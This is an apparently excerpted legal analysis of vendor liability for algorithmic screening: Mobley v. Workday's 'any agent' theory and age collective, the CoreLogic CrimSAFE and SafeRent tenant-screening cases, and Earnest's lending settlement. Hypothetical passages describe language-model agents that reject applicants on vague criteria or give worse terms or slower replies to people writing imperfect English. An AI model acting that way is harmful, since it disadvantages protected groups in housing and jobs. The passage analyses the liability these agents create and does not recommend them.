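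At this stage, Mobley's disparate-impact claims needed only plausible allegations of a practice, a disparity and a causal link between them. The practice was the use of Workday's algorithms to screen applicants. Workday objected that its tools differ from one customer to the next, but Lin found that so many rejections across so many industries made a common discriminatory component plausible. She inferred the disparity from Mobley's more than 100 applications, none of which succeeded. For causation she relied on the rejection emails sent in the middle of the night, the allegation that Workday had used biased training data, and published research on biased algorithms.

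A run of 100 rejections is weaker evidence than it looks. The plaintiffs have since cited testimony from a Workday witness about the numbers for 2024, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). People submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product that year, and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 for every 100 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had an independent 7.6% chance of success, the probability of 100 failures would be

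(1 − 0.076)^100 ≈ 0.0004,

or about 1 in 2,700. But if he was applying for competitive jobs where his chance was 2%, the probability would be 0.98^100 ≈ 0.13. Workday's customers also process so many people that some applicants will have a run like this by bad luck, and those applicants are the likeliest to sue. The run also cannot show whether race, age, disability or something else on his CV was to blame. It justified letting Mobley look for better evidence, which is all that Lin had to decide.

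### What "any agent" covers

Title VII defines an employer as a person or company with at least fifteen employees and "any agent of such a person". The age and disability statutes have similar definitions. Lin's main argument is that since the law forbids employers to discriminate in hiring, and "employer" includes an employer's agents, an agent that discriminates in hiring itself breaks the law. Mobley is trying to hold Workday liable for its own conduct, not vicariously for someone else's, so he doesn't have to prove a case against any of its customers.

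Appeals courts elsewhere had already applied the definition to outside companies. In *Williams v. City of Montgomery* (1984), the Eleventh Circuit held that a third party can count as an employer when an employer delegates traditional employer functions to it, such as hiring or firing. In *Spirt* (1982), the Second Circuit applied Title VII to a benefits administrator that used mortality tables that resulted in higher payments to men than to women. Lin observed that the court in *Spirt* looked at which function the administrator had taken over, not how it did the calculations. If the administrator had instead sold the employer a program that paid women less, the women would have been no better off. She therefore saw no reason to exempt software, and warned that doing so "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". Her reasoning treats Workday as the legal agent, rather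 than its software.

Workday argued at the hearing that the phrase "any agent" makes employers liable for what their agents do, but does not make the agents themselves liable. It relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind Lin, held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII or the age statute. Lin ruled that Workday had waived the argument by raising it so late, and also rejected it on the merits. The Ninth Circuit had reasoned that Congress exempted small employers and so could not have meant to expose individual employees, and that an employer facing liability will control its supervisors. Neither reason fit Workday, because it is not an individual with limited resources and nobody alleged that its customers closely controlled it.

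Workday also argued that this reading would make the separate term "employment agency" redundant. Lin replied that the two categories cover different activities, because agencies find candidates while an employer's agents carry out the employer's own functions, such as rejecting candidates.

Lin had asked Workday to imagine a vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges but hides this from the employers who use it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could not be sued for intentional discrimination it didn't know about, so if vendors were exempt too, nobody would be liable.

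The hypothetical is a good argument for covering agents, but it concerns disparate treatment, and only Mobley's disparate-impact claims survived. An employer can be liable for disparate impact without knowing how its software works, so applicants could in principle sue Workday's customers instead. In practice, applicants rarely know which employers switched on which feature, and one employer's records may be too few to reveal a pattern that is clear across hundreds of employers.

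*Miller* is also harder to set aside than Lin's order suggests. A supervisor who hires and fires for a company is its agent in any ordinary sense, yet the Ninth Circuit refused to hold supervisors liable, so the definition cannot make every agent liable in that circuit. Lin's distinction between supervisors and outside companies makes sense, but it depends on the purposes the Ninth Circuit attributed to Congress as well as on the text. A higher court could see those purposes differently, and the Second Circuit has taken a contrary approach to vendors under housing law.

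### Control over a model the employer cannot inspect

The statutes never define "agent". Lawyers usually look for the ordinary legal meaning in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law. Its definition has four elements:

1. The principal shows that it agrees to the agent's acting for it.
2. The agent acts on the principal's behalf.
3. The agent is subject to the principal's control.
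4. The agent agrees, or simply does what the principal asked.

An employer shows its agreement by signing a contract with Workday and uploading a vacancy. Workday satisfies the second and fourth elements by screening applicants for the employer's purposes and performing the service. Control is harder to establish, because the employer cannot inspect the model's decision rules or supervise each score. A vendor could argue that it is an independent contractor, which delivers a result in its own way, rather than an agent.

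The July 2024 order does not discuss the *Restatement*. Lin treated the absence of close control as a reason for liability, because the lack of control distinguished Workday from the supervisors in *Miller*. That reasoning becomes a problem if a higher court applies the common-law definition, under which Workday would have to be under its customers' control to count as their agent.

Chang (2026) gives the most developed answer in *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay in the Stanford Law Review Online. Chang mainly argues that agency requires a right to control, even if the principal never uses it. According to the *Restatement*'s comments, a person can be an agent even if the principal has no right to control the agent's "exercise of professional judgment". A client who cannot follow a lawyer's reasoning is still the lawyer's principal. An employer likewise gives up only the moment-to-moment screening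 and keeps the right to end the contract, switch features off, change their settings, audit the results and overrule individual recommendations.

Chang calls this arrangement "functional control inversion". In the traditional picture, a principal directs and an agent carries out instructions. In AI hiring, the vendor's system makes the substantive choices and the employer accepts the results but still has the power to step in. Chang coined the phrase but presents it as a name for reasoning already in Lin's order, not as a new doctrine.

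Chang also answers two technical objections. A contract that calls the vendor an independent contractor does not settle whether the vendor is an agent, because courts look at the actual relationship. Some courts require control over the "manner and means" of the work, but they do so when deciding whether an agent is also an employee for whose wrongs the principal must pay. Mobley does not have to meet that stricter test, because he is suing the alleged agent directly.

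The argument about professional judgment is convincing. If agency law required principals to understand their agents' methods, few experts would qualify as agents. The list of powers that employers keep is less helpful, since any customer can cancel a contract and anyone who uses a spreadsheet can ignore what it shows. The power to configure the screening is better evidence of control, but the more an employer configures the software, the more Workday can say it merely carried out the employer's criteria. Mobley has to show that employers kept some control over the task while leaving real discretion to Workday. The two are compatible, since outside recruiters and lawyers routinely work under such arrangements.

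Chang's account of the common law helps to show that Workday is an agent, but it does not overcome *Miller*. The supervisors in *Miller* were agents too, and the Ninth Circuit still held that they were not liable.

### When a vendor only supplies a tool

Lin accepted that many software vendors are not their customers' agents. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over forty, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider that delivers the rejections has taken part in the decision. Lin distinguished Workday because, as Mobley alleged, its software recommended some candidates and rejected others rather than applying employers' criteria "in a rote way."

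Chang turns this into a test of "decisional weight". A vendor that supplies a candidate database without scores or filters has none, while a vendor whose software rejects people before a recruiter sees them has a great deal. Many products only make recommendations, and for those Chang would ask whether recruiters weigh the recommendation or almost always follow it. Plaintiffs might cite a vendor's advertising about saved screening time, or statistics showing that nobody below a certain score gets an interview.

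By this test, a vendor whose language-model agent reads CVs, writes to candidates and decides whom to invite would be a stronger candidate for liability than Workday. Chang would exclude a developer that only publishes a model's weights for others to run, since no employer has delegated anything to it. The position of a developer that hosts a general-purpose model for employers to instruct is less clear. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case, a journalist wrote the prompt, read ChatGPT's answer and recognized within about ninety minutes that it was false. Chang concludes that the journalist was still making the decisions. An employer that connects the same sort of model to its inbox and lets it reject people has delegated much more, but the employer may have designed the screening process itself, which would make it difficult to say that the developer, rather than the employer,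 had taken on the hiring function.

Some plaintiffs have avoided the question of whether a vendor is the employer's agent. In January 2026 applicants sued another hiring vendor, Eightfold AI, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a California law on consumer reports. They allege that it compiled reports on them without their knowledge or consent. According to Chang, they chose these statutes because Eightfold's product only makes recommendations to recruiters, which would make it harder to call the company an agent.

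California's employment regulations include a version of the agency theory. Since October 2025, they have defined "agent" to include anyone who performs a traditional employer function on the employer's behalf, even through an automated decision system. Chang cites this as confirmation of Lin's reasoning, but the regulations can settle only the meaning of California's own statute. Chang also expects vendors and employers to reallocate the cost of liability by contract, as they already do with other legal risks.

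### The age collective of May 2025

Mobley next asked to notify other older applicants so they could join the age claim. Four more people over forty said they had each sent hundreds of applications through Workday and received almost nothing but rejections. The age statute uses a procedure called a collective action, which covers only people who choose to join. At the first stage, the judge considers whether their situations appear similar enough, relying mainly on the complaint's allegations.

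The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed notices to be sent to the proposed group. It includes people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and did not receive an employment recommendation. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending the applicant for hire, and Workday must then have either passed that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

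Workday said the group had no members because its software doesn't recommend anyone. Lin quoted the company's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". She also pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares a CV with a job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A "low" score could amount to being denied a recommendation, even if Workday was right that its AI never rejects anyone without some employer involvement. Lin did not decide whether a "fair" score could too.

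Workday's other objection was that employers choose which features to use and how to use them. Lin found that Workday's recommendation system itself gave the applicants enough in common. The plaintiffs' theory was that the system made older applicants compete on unequal terms, and applicants could suffer that injury whether or not a particular employer relied heavily on the score. For the same reason, applicants could join without proving that they were qualified for the job, though their qualifications might affect damages.

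Workday warned that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period, and that the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin considered this a rough estimate that ignored the limits on who could join. She wrote that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". In July 2025 she added applicants screened with features from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired in 2024. Workday objected that these features were a separate product with different algorithms, but she postponed that issue until after discovery. In December she approved the plan for notifying people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

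### The 2026 rulings on age and California law

Workday then challenged the age claim itself. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have held that only existing employees, not job applicants, can sue for disparate impact under the age statute. A trial court in Lin's district had held the opposite in 2017. Workday argued that this decision rested on deference to the EEOC and was no longer valid after *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended the rule that courts should accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

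On 6 March 2026 Lin ruled for the applicants. As HR Dive (2026) reported, she found that the 2017 decision had not depended on deference. She added that courts may still give weight to a federal agency's interpretation if it is persuasive, and that the EEOC's longstanding view was. In July she refused Workday's request for an immediate appeal because an appeal would not end the case any sooner, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The age claim therefore continues, although two appeals courts have ruled the other way on the same point.

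Chang expects defendants to use *Loper Bright* against the "any agent" theory too, especially since the EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI hiring in January 2025. Chang thinks this argument should fail because the theory comes from the statute and the common law. In *Nationwide Mutual v. Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court held that when Congress uses an established common-law term without defining it, courts should presume it has its common-law meaning. *Loper Bright* requires judges to find a statute's best reading for themselves, which for "agent" means looking to the common law.

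This is right as far as deference goes. Lin issued her order about two weeks after *Loper Bright*, based it on the statutory text and earlier cases, and rejected the EEOC's view of employment agencies in the same opinion. Withdrawing the guidance therefore does not weaken her reasoning. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against disparate-impact liability separately challenges the kind of claim Mobley is making, not the meaning of "agent".

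By then three more named plaintiffs had joined Mobley, and the case also included claims of sex discrimination and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that California law could not apply to people who lived outside the state and were applying for jobs outside it. At a hearing Lin called this position "odd" because it seemed to expose Workday to the laws of every state and country where applicants live, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

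On 22 June 2026 the judge let the California claims proceed because the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed, ran and controlled its screening tools from its headquarters in the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she also refused to make Workday's liability depend on whether its customers were liable. She followed *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. State law is clearer on this point than the federal statutes, under which *Miller* is still an obstacle to the "any agent" theory.

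The same ruling let a disability claim proceed. One plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, alleges that the tools can pick up proxies for illness, such as medical leave or gaps in employment. Workday says the claims are false. In a statement reported in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), it said that its technology looks only at qualifications and that it tests its products to make sure they do not harm protected groups.

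### The fight over class certification

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes. A class includes everyone who fits its description unless they opt out, so it could be far larger than the age collective. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which would lead it to favour people who resemble current staff. Workday disputes that it trains its AI this way. The plaintiffs also point to rejections within hours of applying, and say that a degree from Morehouse could have served as a proxy for Mobley's race.

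Workday responded on 10 November by opposing the classes and moving to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday's arguments appear in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lin has not ruled, and the hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

The plaintiffs challenge three Workday features: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters to reconsider. Workday argues that these are not a single system, because two different companies built them and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If so, evidence of a disparity in one feature would prove little about the others. Lin could perhaps certify a separate class for each feature, but each class would then need its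 own proof.

The company also says that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether the company acted as an agent. Chang's test could hurt the plaintiffs here. If a vendor's status depends on how closely recruiters follow its recommendations, that status may differ between employers and even between recruiters in the same office. Lin's approach in 2025 was better suited to a group claim, because it focused on the recommendations themselves and the unequal competition they allegedly created.

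Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyze age, because the data obtained in discovery does not include it. Without applicants' ages, nobody can calculate selection rates for older and younger applicants, the starting point of a disparate-impact case. Workday says that its tools are not trained to use or even identify protected traits, but they could still rely on proxies for age, and the effect of those proxies is harder to detect without age data.

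The parties may be able to fill the gap. Lin suggested in 2025 that they could estimate age from graduation dates and work history, and Mobley's CV lists 1995 as the year he left Morehouse. Such estimates would be wrong for people who studied late and unavailable for those who omit the date. The missing opinion on causation is not necessarily fatal at this stage either, because the issue is whether the same evidence could settle the question for everyone. But the plaintiffs will have to prove causation eventually, and the judge may reasonably ask how they plan to do it.

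Workday's most interesting argument is that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had enabled none. That undermines the inference Lin drew in 2024, when Workday looked like the common factor in a long run of failed applications. If applicants fail just as often where the features are off, their rejections alone are no reason to blame the AI.

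The comparison still does not show that the features are fair, because it leaves out younger applicants. Suppose that employers without the features advance 5% of both older and younger applicants, while employers with them advance 5% of older applicants and 10% of younger ones. Older applicants advance at the same rate at both, but there is a disparity only at the employers that use the features. A proper test would compare the gap between age groups at the two kinds of employer, allowing for differences in the jobs and the applicants. People who joined a lawsuit after repeated rejections are also a poor sample for measuring how often applicants succeed.

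Finally, Workday says there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the collective. Its own records could help settle this. In 2025 it told the court it could see which customers had enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score. If Lin breaks up the collective, each member would have to pursue their claims individually and would still need data on thousands of other applicants to prove a disparity.

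## CoreLogic and SafeRent: who makes the housing decision

Workday says that employers, not its software, decide whom to reject. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, a tenant-screening company, has already won a federal appeal with a similar defence. Under its new name, SafeRent Solutions, it paid to settle a second case about a different product. In both cases a landlord turned people away after receiving an automated report, but the two products differed greatly in how much of the decision they left to the landlord.

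### What CrimSAFE did and what the landlord chose

Carmen Arroyo lived in a one-bedroom apartment in Windham, Connecticut. Her son Mikhail suffered a severe brain injury in 2015, and in April 2016 she applied to move with him into a larger apartment in the same building. WinnResidential, which managed the building, screened him with CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's criminal-records product.

*Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, 2026) describes how CrimSAFE worked. CoreLogic held criminal records from more than 800 jurisdictions. Each landlord chose which records mattered by type of offence, severity and age, going back up to 99 years for convictions and seven years for charges. When staff entered an applicant's details, CrimSAFE reported whether any record matched those settings, but it did not predict how the applicant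 would behave as a tenant.

Mikhail's report read "Record(s) Found" and included instructions for staff to check that the records applied to him and then follow their own screening policies. WinnResidential had set up the software so that only senior managers could see the records, so the leasing agent who told Mikhail's mother that the application had failed could not see what he had supposedly done. She learned in December that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which the authorities there later withdrew. Fourteen months after she had applied, WinnResidential let Mikhail move in, and it later settled with the family.

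Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, an advocacy group, sued CoreLogic in 2018, alleging that it caused a disparate impact on Hispanic and Black applicants. After a ten-day trial, a judge ruled in July 2023 that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic because the landlord made the decisions. The judge therefore never assessed the plaintiffs' statistics or their less discriminatory alternative. They wanted CoreLogic to stop reporting charges without convictions and convictions more than nine years old, and to attach the underlying records to every unfavourable report.

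### The case for holding the vendor liable

The Act makes it unlawful to refuse to rent a home, to refuse to negotiate, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one because of race or another protected trait. In *Principal Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants, Cross-Appellees*, the plaintiffs' lawyers Dunn, Webber and Kirschner (2023) argued that the last phrase covers any practice that directly and foreseeably makes housing harder to get. Applicants with a clean CrimSAFE result faced no further questions about crime, and those with a bad one were accepted only if the landlord's staff overrode it.

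They also relied on how CoreLogic sold the product. The company offered a cheaper service, CrimCHECK, that supplied criminal records without assessing them, so landlords who paid extra for CrimSAFE presumably meant to use its assessment. Less than nine months before Mikhail's application, CoreLogic had told WinnResidential that its staff would receive an "accept/decline leasing decision". The default message for a bad result had once been "Decline", and according to trial testimony, "Records found" was only a softer way of saying the same thing.

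CoreLogic also made some of the choices itself, because it alone sorted offences into categories, which landlords could not change. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in November 2023 in support of the plaintiffs, cites the trial judge's earlier finding that CrimSAFE grouped certain traffic accidents with vandalism. A landlord that wanted to exclude vandals also had to exclude drivers involved in those accidents.

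The department compared screening companies to insurers. Courts have held that an insurer can make housing unavailable by refusing to cover a home, because lenders won't give a mortgage on an uninsured one. The insurer can be liable even though the lender could waive that requirement. In the department's view, a good screening report has become a similar condition of renting. It accepted that a vendor's lack of control over the final decision was relevant to causation, but did not consider it decisive. It wanted the trial judge to consider how often the landlord departed from CrimSAFE's results, how other landlords used the product and how CoreLogic marketed it.

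### Why CoreLogic won

The appeals court ruled for CoreLogic on 20 February 2026, but it agreed with the plaintiffs that the Act excludes no class of defendants. A company that is not a landlord can therefore be liable. Whether the company caused the harm is part of the first step of the disparate-impact test. For housing, that test comes from a federal rule that the housing department has proposed repealing.

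At that step the plaintiff has to prove proximate cause, a legal limit on how far liability extends along a chain of events. *No disparate impact liability against third-party criminal screening company servicing apartment building* (2026), a lawyers' blog post, points out that this is a different question from whether the report contributed in fact. In *Bank of America v. Miami* (2017), the Supreme Court held that harm under the Act must have a "direct relation" to the defendant's conduct, not just be foreseeable, and that liability does not extend beyond the first step in the chain.

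The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit found several steps between CrimSAFE and Mikhail's rejection. WinnResidential set the screening policy, chose which records counted, and decided who could read them and what message came with the result. It also decided whether a match called for further investigation and whether to accept the applicant. CoreLogic could have refused to report old or unproven charges, but federal law allowed it to report charges for seven years. The judges declined to hold CoreLogic liable for failing to withhold lawful information from landlords that might misuse it.

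The plaintiffs also invoked *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that an employer could be liable when biased supervisors' complaints led an executive to fire someone. The appeals court replied that this rule applies when the decision-maker is a mere conduit for another person's bias. But WinnResidential was applying its own policy, and CoreLogic had supplied accurate information.

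The plaintiffs' strongest fact was that the leasing agent turned Mikhail away without knowing what the record was. The court persuasively responded that CrimSAFE gave every new user the full records by default, and that WinnResidential changed the setting because it worried that staff would let their own interests, such as commissions, influence their decisions. It would be harsh to blame a vendor because a customer switched off a safeguard, though less so when the vendor advertised the option, as CoreLogic did. A vendor that never showed landlords the underlying records could not make this defense.

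The decision's reach is also limited because appeals courts treat proximate cause as a finding of fact and overturn it only for clear error. If another trial judge found that a vendor caused the denials, based on evidence that landlords almost always followed its product's results, an appeals court might uphold that finding too.

A separate ruling makes these cases harder to bring. The court held that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center had no standing to sue, because an organization cannot create an injury by spending money to oppose a company's conduct. The claim on behalf of Black applicants failed too, because the Arroyos are Hispanic. After nearly eight years of litigation, no court had decided whether CrimSAFE had a disparate impact.

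### The credit-reporting claims

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a screening company must show people their files if they provide proper identification. Arroyo, Mikhail's court-appointed conservator, asked for his file. CoreLogic told her to send a power of attorney, which Mikhail could not grant because of his injury. The trial judge held that CoreLogic had wilfully broken the law between June and November 2016, and awarded $1,000 in statutory damages plus punitive damages.

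The appeals court reversed. In November 2016 CoreLogic had dropped its impossible demand and asked instead for a copy of the conservatorship certificate with a visible seal. Arroyo faxed a copy the next day, but the seal did not show, and she never supplied a valid one. She therefore could not prove that the earlier demand had kept the file from her. The court also rejected her claim that CoreLogic's document policy had a disparate impact on disabled people, partly because no other conservator had ever asked the company for a file.

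The right to see a file can matter a great deal to an individual. The court accepted that earlier disclosure would have let Arroyo get the charge dismissed sooner. But the file would not have shown whether CrimSAFE flagged Hispanic applicants more often than others, because that comparison requires data on many people.

### The SafeRent Score and housing vouchers

Mary Louis and Monica Douglas are Black women who rent with housing vouchers, public subsidies that paid about 69% of Louis's rent and 57% of Douglas's. Both applied for apartments in Massachusetts, and the managers rejected both women after SafeRent scored them. The SafeRent Score runs from 200 to 800 and rates how risky an applicant is as a tenant, using credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts and evictions. Landlords choose a minimum score, but they cannot change the formula and do not know how much each factor counts.

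The score did not account for vouchers. According to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the plaintiffs, public authorities pay on average more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. If an apartment cost $1,500 a month, Louis would have paid about $465 herself, but her score would have been the same as if she owed the full amount.

Louis offered references from a landlord and an employer. The management company, Metropolitan, replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening result. Louis took an apartment that cost $200 more a month and was in an area with more crime. Douglas appealed with help from a housing group and eventually got the apartment she had applied for.

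On 26 July 2023, six days after the Connecticut trial judge ruled for the same company, Judge Angel Kelley allowed the housing discrimination claims against SafeRent and Metropolitan to proceed (*Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, 2023). The complaint alleged that SafeRent "effectively controls the decision" because it alone determines how to calculate the scores, and Kelley found this plausible. She distinguished the Connecticut ruling because it followed a trial and concerned a different product.

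SafeRent objected that the plaintiffs had no figures on who had been refused housing. They had national data showing median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. Kelley held that this was enough to infer a disparity at the start of a case, especially since SafeRent kept its formula secret. SafeRent had not created the inequalities behind those scores, but the complaint alleged that it had chosen to rely on credit scores.

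The plaintiffs also sued under Massachusetts antidiscrimination law, which forbids discrimination against voucher holders as well as racial discrimination. It covers fewer kinds of defendants than the federal Act, but it forbids aiding and abetting a violation, and Kelley held that this could cover a company with a role in choosing tenants. She dismissed the claims under the state's consumer protection law because the plaintiffs had not alleged conduct egregious enough to count as unfair.

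### What the 2024 settlement settled

SafeRent agreed to pay $2.275 million, and Kelley approved the settlement on 20 November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) quotes two of its terms. For five years, SafeRent will omit its score, and any accept/decline recommendation based on a score, from the reports covered by the settlement. It must also require customers who request a score to certify that the applicant does not have a housing voucher. If landlords certify truthfully, voucher holders will not be scored, but SafeRent can still score other applicants.

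The settlement therefore addresses the complaint about vouchers better than the one about race. Both groups entitled to compensation were voucher holders. SafeRent can still use the same kinds of credit data to score Black and Hispanic applicants who don't have vouchers.

The settlement also does not establish that SafeRent broke the law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) bars anyone from using the agreement as evidence that the allegations were true, that SafeRent was at fault, or that the case could have gone to trial as a class action. ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* reported that SafeRent maintained its scores comply with the law. No court compared how often applicants of different races were turned away, or decided whether the score predicted missed rent well enough to justify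 any disparity. The 2023 ruling is still useful to future plaintiffs, but it assumed the facts in the complaint were true.

### Filters and scores

The law review article *A Home for Digital Equity*, written before the settlement and the appeal ruling, attributes the different outcomes in 2023 to how the products worked. CrimSAFE filtered records using the landlord's criteria, whereas SafeRent's algorithm produced its own evaluation.

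This distinction is sensible, but neither product fits it perfectly. CoreLogic devised the offence categories itself, and a SafeRent Score led to a rejection only because the landlord had set a minimum. An applicant with a score of 550 would pass at a building that required 500 and fail at one that required 600.

A more precise test is to keep the landlord's instructions fixed and ask whether a different choice by the vendor would have changed the result. WinnResidential's settings covered charges like Mikhail's, so any accurate filter with those settings would have flagged him. But if a landlord wanted to exclude vandals and CrimSAFE also flagged a driver over a traffic accident, the vendor's grouping would have caused the error. Louis might well have passed the same minimum if SafeRent had counted her voucher. By this test, a vendor is responsible for the part of the outcome that comes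 from its judgment, whether its product is called a filter or a score.

It is uncertain whether the Second Circuit would accept that. If any later choice by a landlord breaks the chain of causation, SafeRent would avoid liability too, because landlords set the minimum score and could in principle ignore it. But the court cited the insurance cases with approval, and in those cases a lender's choice always comes between the insurer and the lost home. The court also stressed that the policies WinnResidential applied "did not originate with CoreLogic". A secret formula does originate with the vendor, and a landlord that says it cannot override the result looks much more like a conduit. But the *Staub* rule grew out of cases about biased people, so plaintiffs would have to persuade a court to extend it to a formula, which has no motive.

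### An AI agent that deals with applicants

Suppose a landlord connects a language-model agent to its inbox and tells it to find a reliable tenant quickly. The agent answers enquiries, arranges viewings, screens applicants, negotiates the rent and sends rejections. Neither CoreLogic nor SafeRent involved anything like this, so applying those cases here is an inference.

If the landlord requires an income of 2.5 times the rent and the agent only checks that figure, the agent's vendor is in much the same position as CoreLogic. This would not necessarily change if the agent sent the rejection automatically. CrimSAFE could send rejection letters without any action by the landlord, according to Dunn and colleagues, and the court treated using those letters as the landlord's choice. But if the landlord asks only for someone "reliable", the agent has to work out what that means. The vendor would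 then be more exposed to liability than SafeRent was, because the landlord would not even have set a minimum score or confirmed the rejection.

This applies most clearly to a vendor that runs the agent as a service. A company that only supplies a general-purpose model can argue that the landlord's instructions and set-up are intervening steps. That argument is weaker when the instructions are vague, because the criteria then come largely from the model.

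An AI agent that negotiates with applicants and answers their messages creates risks that a screening score does not. The Fair Housing Act separately forbids refusing to negotiate and discriminating in the terms of a rental. If an agent offers worse terms to people who write in imperfect English, it may disadvantage people of some national origins without rejecting any of them. If it answers them more slowly, the apartment may be gone before they can view it. The closest human comparison is a real estate agent, who can be liable under the Act for steering people to different areas by race.

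A vendor's exposure generally grows as the landlord delegates more, especially when the landlord delegates judgment rather than work. An agent could send every email for a landlord and still apply only the landlord's rules. Delegation does not protect the landlord. Kelley let the claims against Metropolitan go ahead even though Metropolitan had told Louis it could not override the result.

The CoreLogic ruling also gives vendors a reason to add settings, disclaimers and an approval button, whether or not landlords use them. If a landlord approves 99 of every 100 recommendations within seconds, its power to refuse shows little about who decided, which is why the Justice Department wanted evidence of how often landlords overrode the software. But a high approval rate is not conclusive, because the agent may be applying the landlord's criteria correctly.

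### Why employment law may give a different answer

Title VII applies only to the kinds of defendant it lists, so Mobley has to show that Workday is the employers' legal agent. The Fair Housing Act has no such list, as the U.S. Department of Justice stressed. A rejected tenant can therefore sue a vendor that isn't anyone's legal agent, but has to show that the vendor's own practice directly caused the denial.

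As a result, a customer's control over the software can help a plaintiff under the hiring statute and hurt a plaintiff under the housing statute. An employer's right to direct a vendor is evidence that the vendor is its legal agent, but CoreLogic was not liable because the landlord controlled CrimSAFE. A vendor that closely follows its customers' settings may be more likely to be liable in hiring than in housing. A secret score that customers cannot adjust makes causation easier to prove in a housing case, but the employer's lack of control could make agency harder to prove in a hiring case.

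Title VII also describes the harm more broadly than the Fair Housing Act does. It forbids employers to classify applicants in ways that would "tend to deprive" them of job opportunities, while the Fair Housing Act forbids making a home unavailable. The age discrimination statute has wording similar to Title VII's. In the age claim against Workday, Lin accepted that unequal competition could itself be an injury, but the Second Circuit rejected the comparable argument that CoreLogic was liable because it made housing harder to get. The rulings may differ partly because Lin was deciding only whether to notify other applicants, while the CoreLogic ruling followed a full trial.

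## Earnest and Rite Aid: consumer protection law

A tenant or job applicant who sues over an algorithm usually has to rely on a discrimination statute. Regulators can also use consumer protection law, which does not require proof of intent. They have used it against the student lender Earnest and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the legal theory in either case, and both cases concerned scoring or matching software rather than language-model agents.

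### What Massachusetts alleged against Earnest

Earnest Operations makes and refinances student loans. In July 2025 it settled allegations that its lending models could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The details come from the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement that the state files in court instead of a lawsuit.

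Employees built Earnest's first refinancing model, a scorecard, by choosing the variables and weights they thought would predict default. Until September 2017, the model included the Cohort Default Rate, a federal figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. An applicant with a perfect payment record could lose points because other people from the same college had defaulted. Students of different races attend different colleges in different proportions, so the figure can act as a proxy for race. The state alleged that it penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, but did not publish approval rates.

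Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card. The state alleged that this risked a disparity by national origin. Federal lending rules let lenders consider immigration status for some purposes, which gave Earnest an argument. The weakest point in that argument was that Earnest rejected these applicants before considering whether they could repay.

Human judgment made matters worse. Until 2018 underwriters could override the scores and might offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. They had no written policy for exceptions and did not routinely record them. Earnest then designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. This is the problem with labels that Barocas and Selbst described, in which a model learns from past decisions as if they had been correct.

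According to the state, Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Its policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met fair lending rules, but the officer never received a certificate. Federal law entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons, but employees chose the reasons for Earnest's rejection letters from a menu that sometimes omitted some education variables. An applicant whose college had lowered their score could therefore be given a different reason.

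### Two legal routes to the same settlement

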